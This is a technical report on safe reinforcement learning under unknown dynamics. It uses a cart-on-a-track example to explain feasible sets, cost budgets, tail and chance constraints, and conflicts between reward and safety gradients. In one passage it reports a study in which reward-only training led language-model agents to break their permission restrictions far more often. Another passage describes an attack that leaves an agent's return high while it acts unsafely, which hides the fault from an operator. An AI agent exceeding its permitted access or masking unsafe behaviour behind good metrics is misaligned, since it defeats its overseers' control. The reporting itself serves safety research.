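# Safe reinforcement learning when the dynamics are unknown: task performance against safety constraints

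## The learning problem and an example used throughout

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error how to control something such as a robot arm or a car. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and over many trials it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep the machine out of dangerous states, such as a collision with a person.

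Control engineers have methods for keeping a machine safe while it performs a task, provided they can model how the machine responds to each action. When they cannot, as is often the case, the agent has to learn what is dangerous from the same trials in which it learns the task, and the behaviour that earns the most reward may be dangerous.

### A cart on a line

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a safe learning method on a problem small enough to check by hand. A cart moves along a straight track, and the agent controls only its acceleration $a$, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Control engineers call this system a double integrator because integrating acceleration gives velocity, and integrating velocity gives position.

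The *state* is the information that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. The cart's state is its position $p$ and speed $v$, where a positive $v$ means movement to the right. Position alone is not enough, because a cart at rest at 0.5 and a cart passing 0.5 at speed 0.8 will be in different places a moment later.

Time advances in discrete steps. At each step the agent reads the state and chooses an *action*, here an acceleration, and the *dynamics* then give the next state. For a step of length $\Delta t$ the cart's dynamics are approximately

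$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + a_k\,\Delta t .$$

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) models a braking car in the same way, with the distance to an obstacle in place of the position. These dynamics are deterministic. When wind, wear or other road users affect the motion, the dynamics instead give a probability for each possible next state.

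A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The *task policy* is the one the agent learns in order to earn reward. For the cart, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the nearer of two targets, at $p = 2$ and $p = -2$. It is 0 at a target, −1 at $p = 1$ and −2 in the middle of the track.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually discounted:

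$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ normally lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives examples of its effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With steps of 0.1 seconds, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead, which may be less time than a heavy vehicle needs to stop.

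On the cart, with $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still forever gives a return of −200 in the middle, −100 at $p = 1$, and 0 on a target. The cart is safe only while $p$ lies between −1 and 1. Both targets lie outside this range, so an agent that maximizes return alone does best to leave it and stop on a target.

### What "unknown dynamics" means in practice

The dynamics of most robots, unlike the cart's, do not fit on one line. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives friction and contact as examples of effects that are hard to model accurately. This difficulty rules out standard dynamic programming, the classical method that computes the best policy by working backwards from the dynamics.

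The method might be impractical even with an accurate model, because the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Zhang and colleagues also worked with a humanoid robot with 29 joints. If the angle and speed of each joint can each take only ten values, there are already $10^{58}$ combinations.

The designer can still sample by putting the machine in some state, applying an action, and recording the reward and the state that follows. This record is called a *transition*. Here, "unknown dynamics" means that the designer can collect transitions but cannot calculate them in advance.

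Transitions come from a simulator or from the real machine, and the difference matters greatly for safety. A simulator contains equations of motion, but the learning algorithm does not use them and treats the simulator as a black box that returns next states. A simulated crash uses a little computing time, and the designer can usually restart the simulator from whatever state seems instructive. On a real machine, every transition takes real time, and any crash the algorithm samples physically happens.

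Much of the work on unknown dynamics relies on simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained their humanoid's controller in simulation and then demonstrated it on a physical robot. Their method stores unsafe transitions and keeps learning from them, which is sensible in a simulator, but collecting those transitions on the robot itself would risk damaging it. To judge a claim that a method needs no model, readers therefore need to know where its transitions came from and how many of them were violations. A simulator also only approximates the robot, so some of the real dynamics remain unknown however long the training lasts.

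### Improving a policy from samples

Let $\theta$ denote the policy's adjustable parameters (the weights, if the policy is a neural network) and $J(\theta)$ its average return. The *policy gradient* is the vector of rates at which $J$ changes with each parameter, and it points in the direction in which $J$ rises fastest. The training algorithm changes $\theta$ by a small step in that direction, gathers new runs with the updated policy, and repeats.

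Unknown dynamics ought to make this impossible, since the return depends on where the actions lead. There is a way round, and Gammelli and colleagues derive it in full. The probability of a whole run $\tau$ is a product. It starts with the probability of the first state. Each step then contributes the probability that the policy picks the action and the probability that the dynamics produce the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

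$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \log P(s_0) + \sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k) + \sum_k \log P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k).$$

Only the middle term contains $\theta$. When we differentiate with respect to $\theta$, the dynamics drop out. Because $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, the gradient becomes an average over runs,

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\; R(\tau)\Big],$$

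where $R(\tau)$ is the return of the run. The designer can estimate it by running the policy many times and averaging. In effect, actions from runs with a high return become more likely and actions from runs with a low return become less likely.

The policy has to choose its actions partly at random for this to work, because an agent that always takes the same action in a given state learns nothing about the alternatives. This randomness occasionally makes the cart accelerate suddenly near the edge.

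The derivation does not require $R$ to be a reward, so we can replace it with the total harm of the run. The same formula then gives the direction in which harm rises fastest, and a step in the opposite direction reduces it. The designer can estimate the gradients of both reward and harm from the same runs.

The estimate is noisy because two runs of the same policy can end very differently, and the formula credits every action in a run with the whole run's return, including the part due to chance. The usual remedy is a *critic*, a second learned function $V(s)$ that estimates the return from state $s$ onward. After each transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves $V(s)$ a little towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.

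Suppose the cart is at rest at $p = 1$ and stays there, and the critic's estimate is −90. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the new target is $-1 + 0.99 \times (-90) = -90.1$, so the estimate moves down slightly and, with enough repetitions, reaches the correct value of −100. The algorithm then evaluates an action by whether its outcome was better than the critic's estimate for that state, which is a much steadier signal than the return of an entire run. Methods of this type are called *actor-critic* methods, where the actor is the policy.

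A critic can also estimate future harm, and safe reinforcement learning relies heavily on critics that do. Their accuracy depends on the data. If the agent has seldom been near the edge at high speed, the critic's estimates for such states are mostly extrapolation, and errors matter most in those states.

All of this is *model-free* learning, meaning that the algorithm never estimates the dynamics. A *model-based* algorithm fits a model of the dynamics to the recorded transitions, then uses it to plan or to train the policy on simulated runs. Murphy notes that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, which is a problem when each interaction is expensive.

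A model also helps with safety because it lets the agent evaluate an action before executing it, but the evaluation can be wrong if the model is inaccurate. If the cart has never braked harder than 0.3, its data fit a cart whose brakes fail at 0.5 just as well as one that can brake at 1. *Model uncertainty* is what the data leave undecided about the dynamics.

### Safe now, and able to stay safe

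To speak about danger precisely, the designer supplies a *harm function* $h$, which gives each state a number. The number is positive when the state is unsafe, and larger when the violation is worse. For the cart,

$$h(p, v) = |p| - 1 .$$

At $p = 0.5$ the harm is −0.5, and at $p = 1.12$ it is 0.12. The *safe set* consists of the states where $h \le 0$, here those with $p$ between −1 and 1. Some papers use the opposite sign. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), for example, the constraint function for a robot near a wall is its distance to the wall, which is positive when the robot is safe. Writing down $h$ does not require knowing the dynamics. The requirement on $h$ over a whole run is a separate choice. It could forbid any violation, for example, or set a cost budget that caps the expected total cost.

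The safe set has an obvious defect as a guide to action, which is that it ignores momentum. Suppose the cart moves right at speed $v$ and brakes as hard as it can, at 1. It stops after $v$ units of time, its average speed on the way is $v/2$, and so it covers a distance of

$$\frac{v^2}{2}.$$

At speed 0.8 the cart needs a distance of 0.32 to stop. If it brakes from $p = 0.5$, it can stop at 0.82, well inside the limit. From $p = 0.8$ it cannot stop before 1.12, so no sequence of actions will keep it inside the limit, even though the constraint is still satisfied at that moment, with $h = -0.2$.

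The *feasible set* contains the states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A cart inside the limits is in this set if $p + v^2/2 \le 1$ when it is moving right, or if $p - v^2/2 \ge -1$ when it is moving left. The *safety value* of a state is the lowest peak harm still achievable from there, and the feasible states are those where this value is zero or less.

| Position | Speed | Harm now | Safety value | Status |
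|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.18 | feasible |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.12 | safe now, infeasible |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.02 | feasible, barely |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | feasible, moving away from the edge |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | unsafe already |

Safe but infeasible states are not rare. Zhang and colleagues tested their controllers from 4,096 starting states, with position and speed each drawn at random between −1 and 1. All were in the safe set, but 350 were infeasible. The stopping-distance formula predicts one in twelve, or about 341.

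The formula holds in continuous time. In the step-by-step equations above, the cart moves throughout each step at the speed it had at the start, so it travels slightly further while braking. At speed 0.8, the stopping distance is 0.36 with steps of 0.1 and 0.324 with steps of 0.01, compared with 0.32 by the formula. The difference hardly matters in the middle of the track, but a cart at $p = 0.66$ and speed 0.8 stops at 0.98 by the formula and at 1.02 with steps of 0.1.

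The example is common in the literature, but the terms vary. *Viability kernel*, *maximal safe set* and *largest feasible set* are all names for what this report calls the feasible set. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) uses the term "inevitable" collision states for states that are still safe but from which a violation can no longer be avoided, and illustrates them with a car heading for a wall. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle.

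Good performance tends to bring the cart to the edge of the feasible set. The reward increases with distance from the middle, so a cart that starts at rest at $p = 0$ and must stay safe does best to accelerate fully to $p = 0.5$, where its speed is 1, then brake fully and stop exactly at $p = 1$. Throughout the second half of the run, $p + v^2/2$ equals 1, which is the edge of the feasible set, so the cart will pass $p = 1$ if the agent brakes even slightly late.

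Some papers, including one by Hao and colleagues, also define a feasible set for one particular policy as the set of states from which that policy never causes a violation. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that this set is never larger than the feasible set itself. For example, a policy that never brakes harder than 0.5 has a stopping distance of $v^2$. From $p = 0.5$ and $v = 0.8$ it takes the cart to 1.14, although a better policy would stop it at 0.82.

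Suppose instead that the brakes are worn and can deliver at most 0.5. The cart again ends up at 1.14, but this time no policy could have done better, so the state is infeasible. The safe set is the same in both cases because it depends only on $h$, while the feasible set also depends on the dynamics. More training can help only if the policy brakes more gently than the brakes allow. An agent that has never braked harder than 0.5 cannot tell from its own data whether the limit comes from its policy or its brakes. To find out, it has to try braking harder, preferably near the middle of the track.

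## Stating the safety requirement

The harm function $h$ defines which states are unsafe. The designer still has to decide how often the agent may enter them and how severe the harm may be, and express this as a formula a training algorithm can use. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common formulas. The choice matters because a policy can satisfy one formula and badly violate another.

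### A budget for expected cost

The most common choice is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a book of that name in 1999. Each transition yields a reward $r_k$ and, separately, a safety cost $c_k \ge 0$. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost budget. Both expectations average over the starting states, the policy's random choices and the dynamics. For the cart, the simplest cost is 1 for every step with $h > 0$ and 0 otherwise, so that a run's cost is the number of steps it spends outside the limits. Costs need not be violations at all. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave a simulated walking robot a battery budget, with a cost at each step that grows with the square of its effort.

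People use CMDPs largely because they are tractable. Total cost has the same form as return, so the same critics and policy gradients work for both. With known dynamics and finitely many states, the CMDP becomes a linear program, which computers solve reliably, because expected cost is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair (Lu and Yi, 2026, *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*). With unknown dynamics, most methods instead weigh cost against reward with a multiplier.

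*Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) handles any requirement that a set of expected values lie in a convex region. In its grid-world test, the agent had to keep its chance of hitting a rock low and spread its visits evenly over the grid.

Averaging cost over runs can hide rare runs with very high costs. Safety Gymnasium, a popular collection of simulated test tasks, usually uses runs of 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. If one run in 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the rest have none, the mean is 10, well within the budget.

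A policy for the cart could exploit this. Starting from rest in the middle of the track, it drives right in every run. In 39 runs out of 40 it stops at the limit, $p = 1$, and in the other it continues to the target at $p = 2$ and stays there. Its expected cost is at most 25, and its average return is higher than that of any policy that always stays within the limit. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) write more generally that an optimal CMDP policy may mix rare catastrophic behavior with frequent, overly cautious behavior.

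*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has an even simpler example. At each step the agent can go left, for one unit of reward and one of damage, or go right and finish. If no run may exceed 5 units of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only the expected damage must stay within 5, going left with probability 5/6 at every step is optimal too. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but about one run in seven under the random policy takes more than 10 units of damage.

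Discounting the costs also allows a policy to meet the budget while violating the safety limit for most of a run. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 200 counts only 0.13 times as much as one at the start, and a run made up entirely of violations has a discounted cost of at most 100. If the cart stays inside for 138 steps and then leaves for good, its discounted cost is just under 25, so it meets the budget in every run despite spending the other 862 steps outside.

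The safety requirement doesn't need a discount, although critics usually need one to learn. It is safer to set the limit on the undiscounted cost of a run and use discounted cost only inside the critic, as *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) does.

### A limit on the worst runs

One way to look past the mean is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, which statisticians call *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) was an early attempt to train policies under such a limit. For a worst fraction $\alpha$, the requirement is

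$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du \;\le\; d,$$

where $C$ is the undiscounted cost of a run and $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of runs do not exceed. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 recorded runs, this is the mean of the ten costliest. Some papers write $\alpha$ for the fraction of runs outside the tail, so their 0.9 is the 0.1 used here.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this quantity for five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. The budget was 25, and the worst tenth of runs averaged between 110 and 455. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so the results mainly show that training failed to meet even the weaker requirement. The gap between mean and tail is isolated in one case, the algorithm constrained policy optimization (CPO) on the easiest task. Its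 mean cost was 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. It also hardly did the task, with a return of 2.9 against about 25 for the best performers.

A limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of runs still allows some bad runs. If one run in 100 has a cost of 200 and the rest have zero cost, the worst tenth averages 20 and meets the limit. The designer needs a smaller $\alpha$ to catch that run, but at $\alpha = 0.01$ a batch of 1,000 runs contains only ten that can be used to estimate the tail.

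### A limit on the probability of a violation

Where any violation at all is a failure, it makes more sense to count failed runs. A *chance constraint* limits their share:

$$\Pr\Big(\max_{0 \le k \le T} h(s_k) > 0\Big) \le \delta.$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the run. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, among others, for a humanoid robot and a drone. Lu and Yi use a variant, $\Pr(C > d) \le \delta$, which allows small costs and counts only runs that exceed the budget $d$. Tangri and Calliess point out that a CVaR limit of $d$ with $\alpha = \delta$ is stricter than this variant, so any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the variant.

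Neither chance constraint accounts for how badly a run fails. The table compares four hypothetical policies. The limit is 25 for both the mean and the average of the worst tenth, and 2% for the share of runs with any violation.

| Costs of the runs | Mean | Worst tenth | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| every run costs 20 | 20, pass | 20, pass | 100%, fail |
| 1 in 10 costs 100 | 10, pass | 100, fail | 10%, fail |
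| 1 in 100 costs 1,000 | 10, pass | 100, fail | 1%, pass |
| 1 in 100 costs 200 | 2, pass | 20, pass | 1%, pass |

Safety requirements don't fall on a single scale from lax to strict, because the tail limit and the chance constraint each allow a policy that the other rules out. The tail limit allows the policy with a small cost in every run, and the chance constraint allows the policy with one disastrous run in 100.

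A designer can still enforce a chance constraint with CMDP tools. The probability of any violation is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of $\delta$ on that number keeps the probability at or below $\delta$. This budget is often much stricter than necessary. If a typical violation lasts 50 steps, a budget of 0.01 permits a violation in only one run in 5,000, although the chance constraint would allow one in 100.

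Discounting the cost weakens this guarantee. For a run of 500 steps and a discount of 0.99, Mestres and colleagues show that the guaranteed upper limit on the violation probability grows by a factor of about 30, from an intended 1% to 30%. With a discount of 0.999, it rises to only 1.3%. They also give a tighter budget that restores the intended limit. When they trained directly on whether a run contained a violation, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was so sparse, and they returned to a cumulative cost for their experiments. A designer can therefore train the policy on a different formula from the one that states the requirement, provided the designer knows how one bounds the other.

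### A constraint at every step, and avoidance with probability one

The designer can also constrain each step separately, with $\mathbb{E}[c_k] \le \xi_k$ or, more strictly, $c_k \le \xi_k$ with certainty. The threshold $\xi_k$ may change over time, for example when a car enters a zone with a lower speed limit.

A run can be likely to violate the constraints even when each step is very likely to be safe. If the cart is inside its limits with probability 99% at each of 500 steps, and violations at different steps are independent, it completes the whole run safely only 0.7% of the time. Real violations tend to cluster, so the true figure would be higher, but it can't be calculated from the per-step probability alone. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that a high probability of being safe, averaged over the steps, is necessary but not sufficient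 for a safe run. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Airaldi, De Schutter and Dabiri, 2025) deals with this by dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps, so a 1% risk over 500 steps becomes a 1 in 50,000 risk at each step.

Wachi and colleagues show that a hard limit on the total cost of every run can be restated as a constraint on each step. If the limit is 25 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 20, the next step may add at most 5. The policy must therefore take the accumulated cost into account, so the designer adds the remaining budget to the state.

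The strictest requirement is that no violation ever happens:

$$\Pr\big(h(s_k) \le 0 \ \text{for all } k\big) = 1.$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety-critical systems need this form of requirement. It objects that CMDPs permit rare catastrophes in individual runs, whereas engineers specify operating conditions under which a given failure must never occur. It notes that its own requirement is the extreme case of a CMDP with a budget of zero.

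The objection holds for cost functions that assign 1 to every unsafe step, as most benchmarks do. It is weaker if the designer weights events by severity. If a crash has a weight of 1,000,000, a budget of 25 permits at most one crash in 40,000 runs. The designer then has to decide how many scratches equal a crash, and the algorithm has to learn from an event it almost never samples.

Data alone cannot support a claim of avoidance with probability one. The proof by Oh and colleagues assumes that every run starts in the feasible set and that there is a perfect safety filter, which replaces an action only when the action would leave that set. To build such a filter, the designer must know the feasible set, which depends on the dynamics.

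The disturbances must also have a known maximum. If gusts of wind push the cart and their strength follows a normal distribution, a gust of any strength is possible and no policy can keep the cart inside with certainty, which is why Airaldi and colleagues use a probability limit. A requirement that the cart never leave therefore applies only as long as no gust exceeds a maximum strength, which the designer has to specify.

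### Matching the form to the harm

A constraint on expected cost suits wear and energy use. For an operator with many machines, total wear or energy use is roughly the mean per run times the number of runs, so the mean is the right quantity to limit. An easy run on one machine offsets a hard run on another.

Discomfort does not average out in the same way, because a smooth ride for one passenger does not help the next. A limit on discomfort in the worst tenth of trips fits better, perhaps with a cap on acceleration at every step. For collisions with people, the requirement can be avoidance with probability one if someone can credibly bound the disturbances, and otherwise a very small probability of collision per run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matches forms of requirement to problems similarly, and concludes that no single algorithm solves all of the problems.

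The forms also differ in how much data they need. When an algorithm estimates a violation probability $p$ by counting failures in $N$ runs, the standard error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$ as a fraction of $p$. With 10,000 runs, the error is about 10% of $p$ if $p$ is 1%, but as large as $p$ itself if $p$ is 0.01%. CVaR estimates likewise get noisier as $\alpha$ shrinks.

It is tempting to save data by assuming a shape for the tail. In the battery task, a normal distribution fitted to the costs understated the violation rate by a factor of about two million. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality instead, which holds for every distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

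$$\Pr(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2} \qquad (\mu < d).$$

The bound makes the method too cautious. For the policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in one run out of 100, the bound on the probability of exceeding a budget of 25 is 98%, while the true probability is 1%. In the paper's battery task, the method violated the constraint in 0.2% of runs, although 2% was permitted, and its return was 81. A less careful method violated the constraint in 3% of runs and had a return of 203.

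Chance constraints are harder to compute with than CMDPs because the set of acceptable policies is no longer convex. Lu and Yi show that chance constraints need not require many more samples. In their setting, the number of transitions needed to certify safety grows as $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the comparison policy beats the permitted violation rate, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. They also prove that no method can do much better. The result assumes finitely many states, a solver for the planning problem, and the ability to sample any state at will, which in practice requires a simulator.

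### Safe during training, or only afterwards

All of these formulas apply to one policy, and training produces thousands. A requirement on the finished policy leaves the earlier ones free. The stricter alternative, which Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adopt, is that the policy $\pi_n$ in every training run $n$ must satisfy the constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_n}\Big[\sum_k c_k\Big] \le d \qquad \text{for all } n.$$

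Few popular methods guarantee safety during training. In their survey, Wachi and colleagues list only one method, DOPE, with a proven guarantee during training among those that learn by interaction under an expected-cost budget. For CPO and several other widely used algorithms, they list no guarantee even after training. Guarantees during training are much more common among methods that constrain each step. *Offline* methods learn only from recorded data, so training them adds no new danger, though the finished policy may still be unsafe.

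Safety from the first run requires knowledge from outside the training data, because the agent has no transitions before that run and any policy could cause harm under some conceivable dynamics. Vignola and colleagues therefore assume an initial model with a known bound on its error, which can come from a simulator or old recordings. They also assume that at least one policy meets the budget, with some margin, under every model within that bound. Under these assumptions, they prove that, with high probability, all the policies executed during training meet the budget. The budget limits expected cost, so an individual run may still exceed it.

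Even when every policy has a limit, violations can add up over training. If each policy may violate the constraint in 1% of runs, 10,000 training runs can include 100 violations. If one fall would destroy the robot, the designer should start from the acceptable risk for all of training. To keep the expected number of falls over those 10,000 runs to 0.1, the designer has to set the limit per run at one in 100,000.

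### What to write down before training

The designer should first fix the constraint's formula, its numbers and the policies it covers. Changing these after seeing the results makes it easy to choose a form that the policy happens to pass. Moghimi and Ávila Pires's policies allow some flexibility because they take the cost budget as an input, which the operator can change without retraining. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a budget of zero can lead to very poor task performance, so it is not automatically the cautious choice.

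The lowest achievable violation rate depends on the starting states. In the cart test by Zhang and colleagues, 8.5% of the starting states were infeasible, so no policy could have kept the violation rate below 8.5%. Averaging over starting states can also hide consistent failures from a few of them. A policy that crashes every time it starts in one particular corner will pass a 1% limit if only 1% of runs start there. Where that is unacceptable, the requirement has to hold from each starting state separately.

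The meaning of a violation probability depends on the time horizon. A probability of 1% per ten-second run amounts to 97% over an hour, if the runs are independent. The requirement should also cover the state in which a run ends. If a run stops while the cart is at $p = 0.8$ with speed 0.8, it contains no violation, although a crash has become unavoidable. Requiring the run to end in a feasible state, or with the cart at rest, rules out such cases.

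Last, the designer has to say whether violations in a simulator count. Usually they should not, because they harm nobody, but simulated violations by the finished policy are still evidence about how it will behave on the real machine.

A complete requirement for the cart might be that, on the real track, from every starting state that is feasible with a margin of 0.05, the probability that $|p|$ exceeds 1 at any time within an hour is at most one in 1,000. The probability of any violation across all training on the real track would also have to be at most one in 1,000. The requirement would not limit violations in the simulator.

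## Finding where performance and safety conflict

A policy that respects a safety constraint often earns less reward than one trained on reward alone. There are three possible causes. The behaviour that earns the most reward may itself be unsafe. Training steps that raise reward may also make the policy less safe, and vice versa. Or the agent may have too little experience of danger to know how close it can safely go. Papers tend to call all three a trade-off between safety and performance, but a designer who mistakes the first cause for one of the others can spend weeks tuning an algorithm to recover reward that the constraint makes unattainable.

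### When the best-rewarded policy is unsafe

With a discount factor of 0.99, a cart that rests at the limit, $p = 1$, has a return 100 lower than one that rests on its target, $p = 2$. The constraint causes this difference, and better training cannot reduce it because no safe position gives a reward above −1.

The loss in return is somewhat smaller for a cart that starts at rest in the middle, because it takes time to reach either position. With steps of 0.1, the cart's return is about −110 if it stops at $p = 1$ and about −28 if it drives on to $p = 2$, a difference of about 82.

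*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as *tempting* if it has a higher return than the best policy that meets the constraint. Every tempting policy therefore violates the constraint.

To check whether a task has tempting policies, the designer can train a policy in a simulator on reward alone and test it against the safety requirement. If the policy passes, and training has gone well, the constraint does not reduce the achievable return. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) call such a constraint loose in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*. If the policy fails, the constraint is probably tight, but training may have missed a safe policy with the same return. The designer can check for this by training again with a small penalty for violations. If the violations disappear and the return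 stays the same, performance and safety do not conflict in this task.

Whether performance and safety conflict depends on the cost budget as well as the task. A cart that drives to $p = 2$ spends about 985 steps of a 1,000-step run outside the limits. A budget of 25 rules this out, but a budget of 990 would allow it.

The reward-only run is useful even when the constrained policy looks good. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), language-model agents worked under restricted permissions. Before training, they completed the task without breaking the restrictions in 72.9% of attempts. Training on reward alone lowered this to 25.0%, while training with a penalty for violations raised it to 91.7%. The penalized agents improved on the original ones in both compliance and useful work, so without the reward-only run, a designer could have concluded that the two did not conflict.

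Tempting policies also create a risk after training. If faulty sensor readings make a robot earn more reward than the best safe policy would, the robot must be violating the constraint. Liu and colleagues exploited this by altering a trained agent's observations to maximize its reward. The attack made the agent behave unsafely while its return stayed high, so an operator monitoring only the return would not have noticed.

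### When a violation also forfeits reward

Performance and safety agree when a violation ends the run and the agent loses reward it would have earned. Sun and colleagues give the example of simulated walking robots that earn reward for moving forward and whose runs end when they fall, so the best policy for reward alone already avoids falling. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), a safety critic sped up learning for a similar reason. Without it, the agent kept trying new policies, and the unsafe ones ended runs early with low reward.

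Ending the run at a violation deters the agent only if continuing would earn it more reward than stopping. The cart's rewards are never positive, so an early end spares it further negative rewards. If crossing the limit ends the run with no other penalty, a cart that starts in the middle can accelerate straight out in 15 steps, for a return of about −24. That is far better than stopping at $p = 1$ and slightly better than driving to the target, so the best policy is to violate the limit.

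Sun and colleagues prove that ending the run leads to the right policy if the agent also receives a low enough final reward. For the cart, this reward must be slightly below −100, the return from resting at the limit forever.

### When training updates oppose each other

Even if a good safe policy exists, training may struggle to reach it. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the return and $g_c$ the gradient of the expected cost, both with respect to the policy's parameters. The updates conflict when the reward-raising direction $g_r$ and the cost-lowering direction $-g_c$ are more than 90 degrees apart, that is, when

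$$g_r \cdot (-g_c) < 0 .$$

Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the return and the expected cost with respect to the policy parameters. A small step $\alpha g_r$ changes the expected cost by about $\alpha\, g_r \cdot g_c$, so performance and safety conflict when this inner product is positive. For example, if a policy has two parameters, with $g_r = (3, 1)$ and $g_c = (2, -1)$, the inner product is 5. A step with $\alpha = 0.01$ then raises the return by about 0.10 and the expected cost by about 0.05.

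Papers differ on the sign of the cost gradient. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same $g_c$ as here, so it defines conflict as a positive inner product of the two gradients. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost gradient that points towards lower cost, so the gradients conflict when the angle between them is above 90 degrees. Its method removes the opposing parts by projection.

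Performance and safety updates can conflict during training even when the best-rewarded policy is safe. If the cart's targets were at ±0.5, well inside the limits, a cart that still brakes too gently might earn more reward by setting off faster, because it would reach the target sooner, but it would also overshoot the limit more often. The conflict would disappear once the cart learned to brake. Conversely, the updates can agree for a while even when the best-rewarded policy is unsafe. With targets at ±2, a cart that overshoots to $p = 5$ gains reward and reduces its peak harm by turning back earlier. The two aims conflict only once the cart stops overshooting the target.

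To log the conflict, the training program computes both gradients at each update, before any multiplier or projection combines them, and records the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{-\,g_r \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_r\rVert\,\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

In the example above, the cosine is −0.71. Estimating $g_r$ from one half of the runs and $g_c$ from the other half is best, because chance events that affect reward and cost together can look like a conflict if both estimates come from the same runs. The sign at a single update means little, because with 10,000 parameters the cosine between two unrelated gradients is typically about 0.01 or −0.01. The average over many updates is more informative. The program should also record the current cost, since a conflict hardly matters while the policy is well within its budget.

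It also helps to log the update the algorithm actually applies. In the tests in *SB-TRPO* (2025), CPO's updates were mostly at 90 degrees or more to the reward gradient, so they either left task performance unchanged or reduced it. The updates of the paper's own method were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees on one driving task, so they still improved performance.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that opposing updates explain why one of the methods they tested drove the cart over the limit, but they didn't measure the gradients, which could have ruled this explanation out. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) ran a test similar to the one above, checking how often reward and cost favoured opposing changes to the agent's actions. In simulated navigation tasks this happened in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and in fewer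 than 2% in one task, so their technique for resolving such conflicts made little difference there. The main obstacle was that the cost critic underestimated future cost, because the agent seldom received a cost signal.

### When learning about danger requires approaching it

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023), an agent that learns by interaction and starts without knowing the costs cannot avoid some violations. As its policy becomes safer, the agent has fewer violations to learn from. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) found that violations made up less than 1% of the stored transitions in nearly all their tasks, which made the agent's estimates of which states are safe less accurate.

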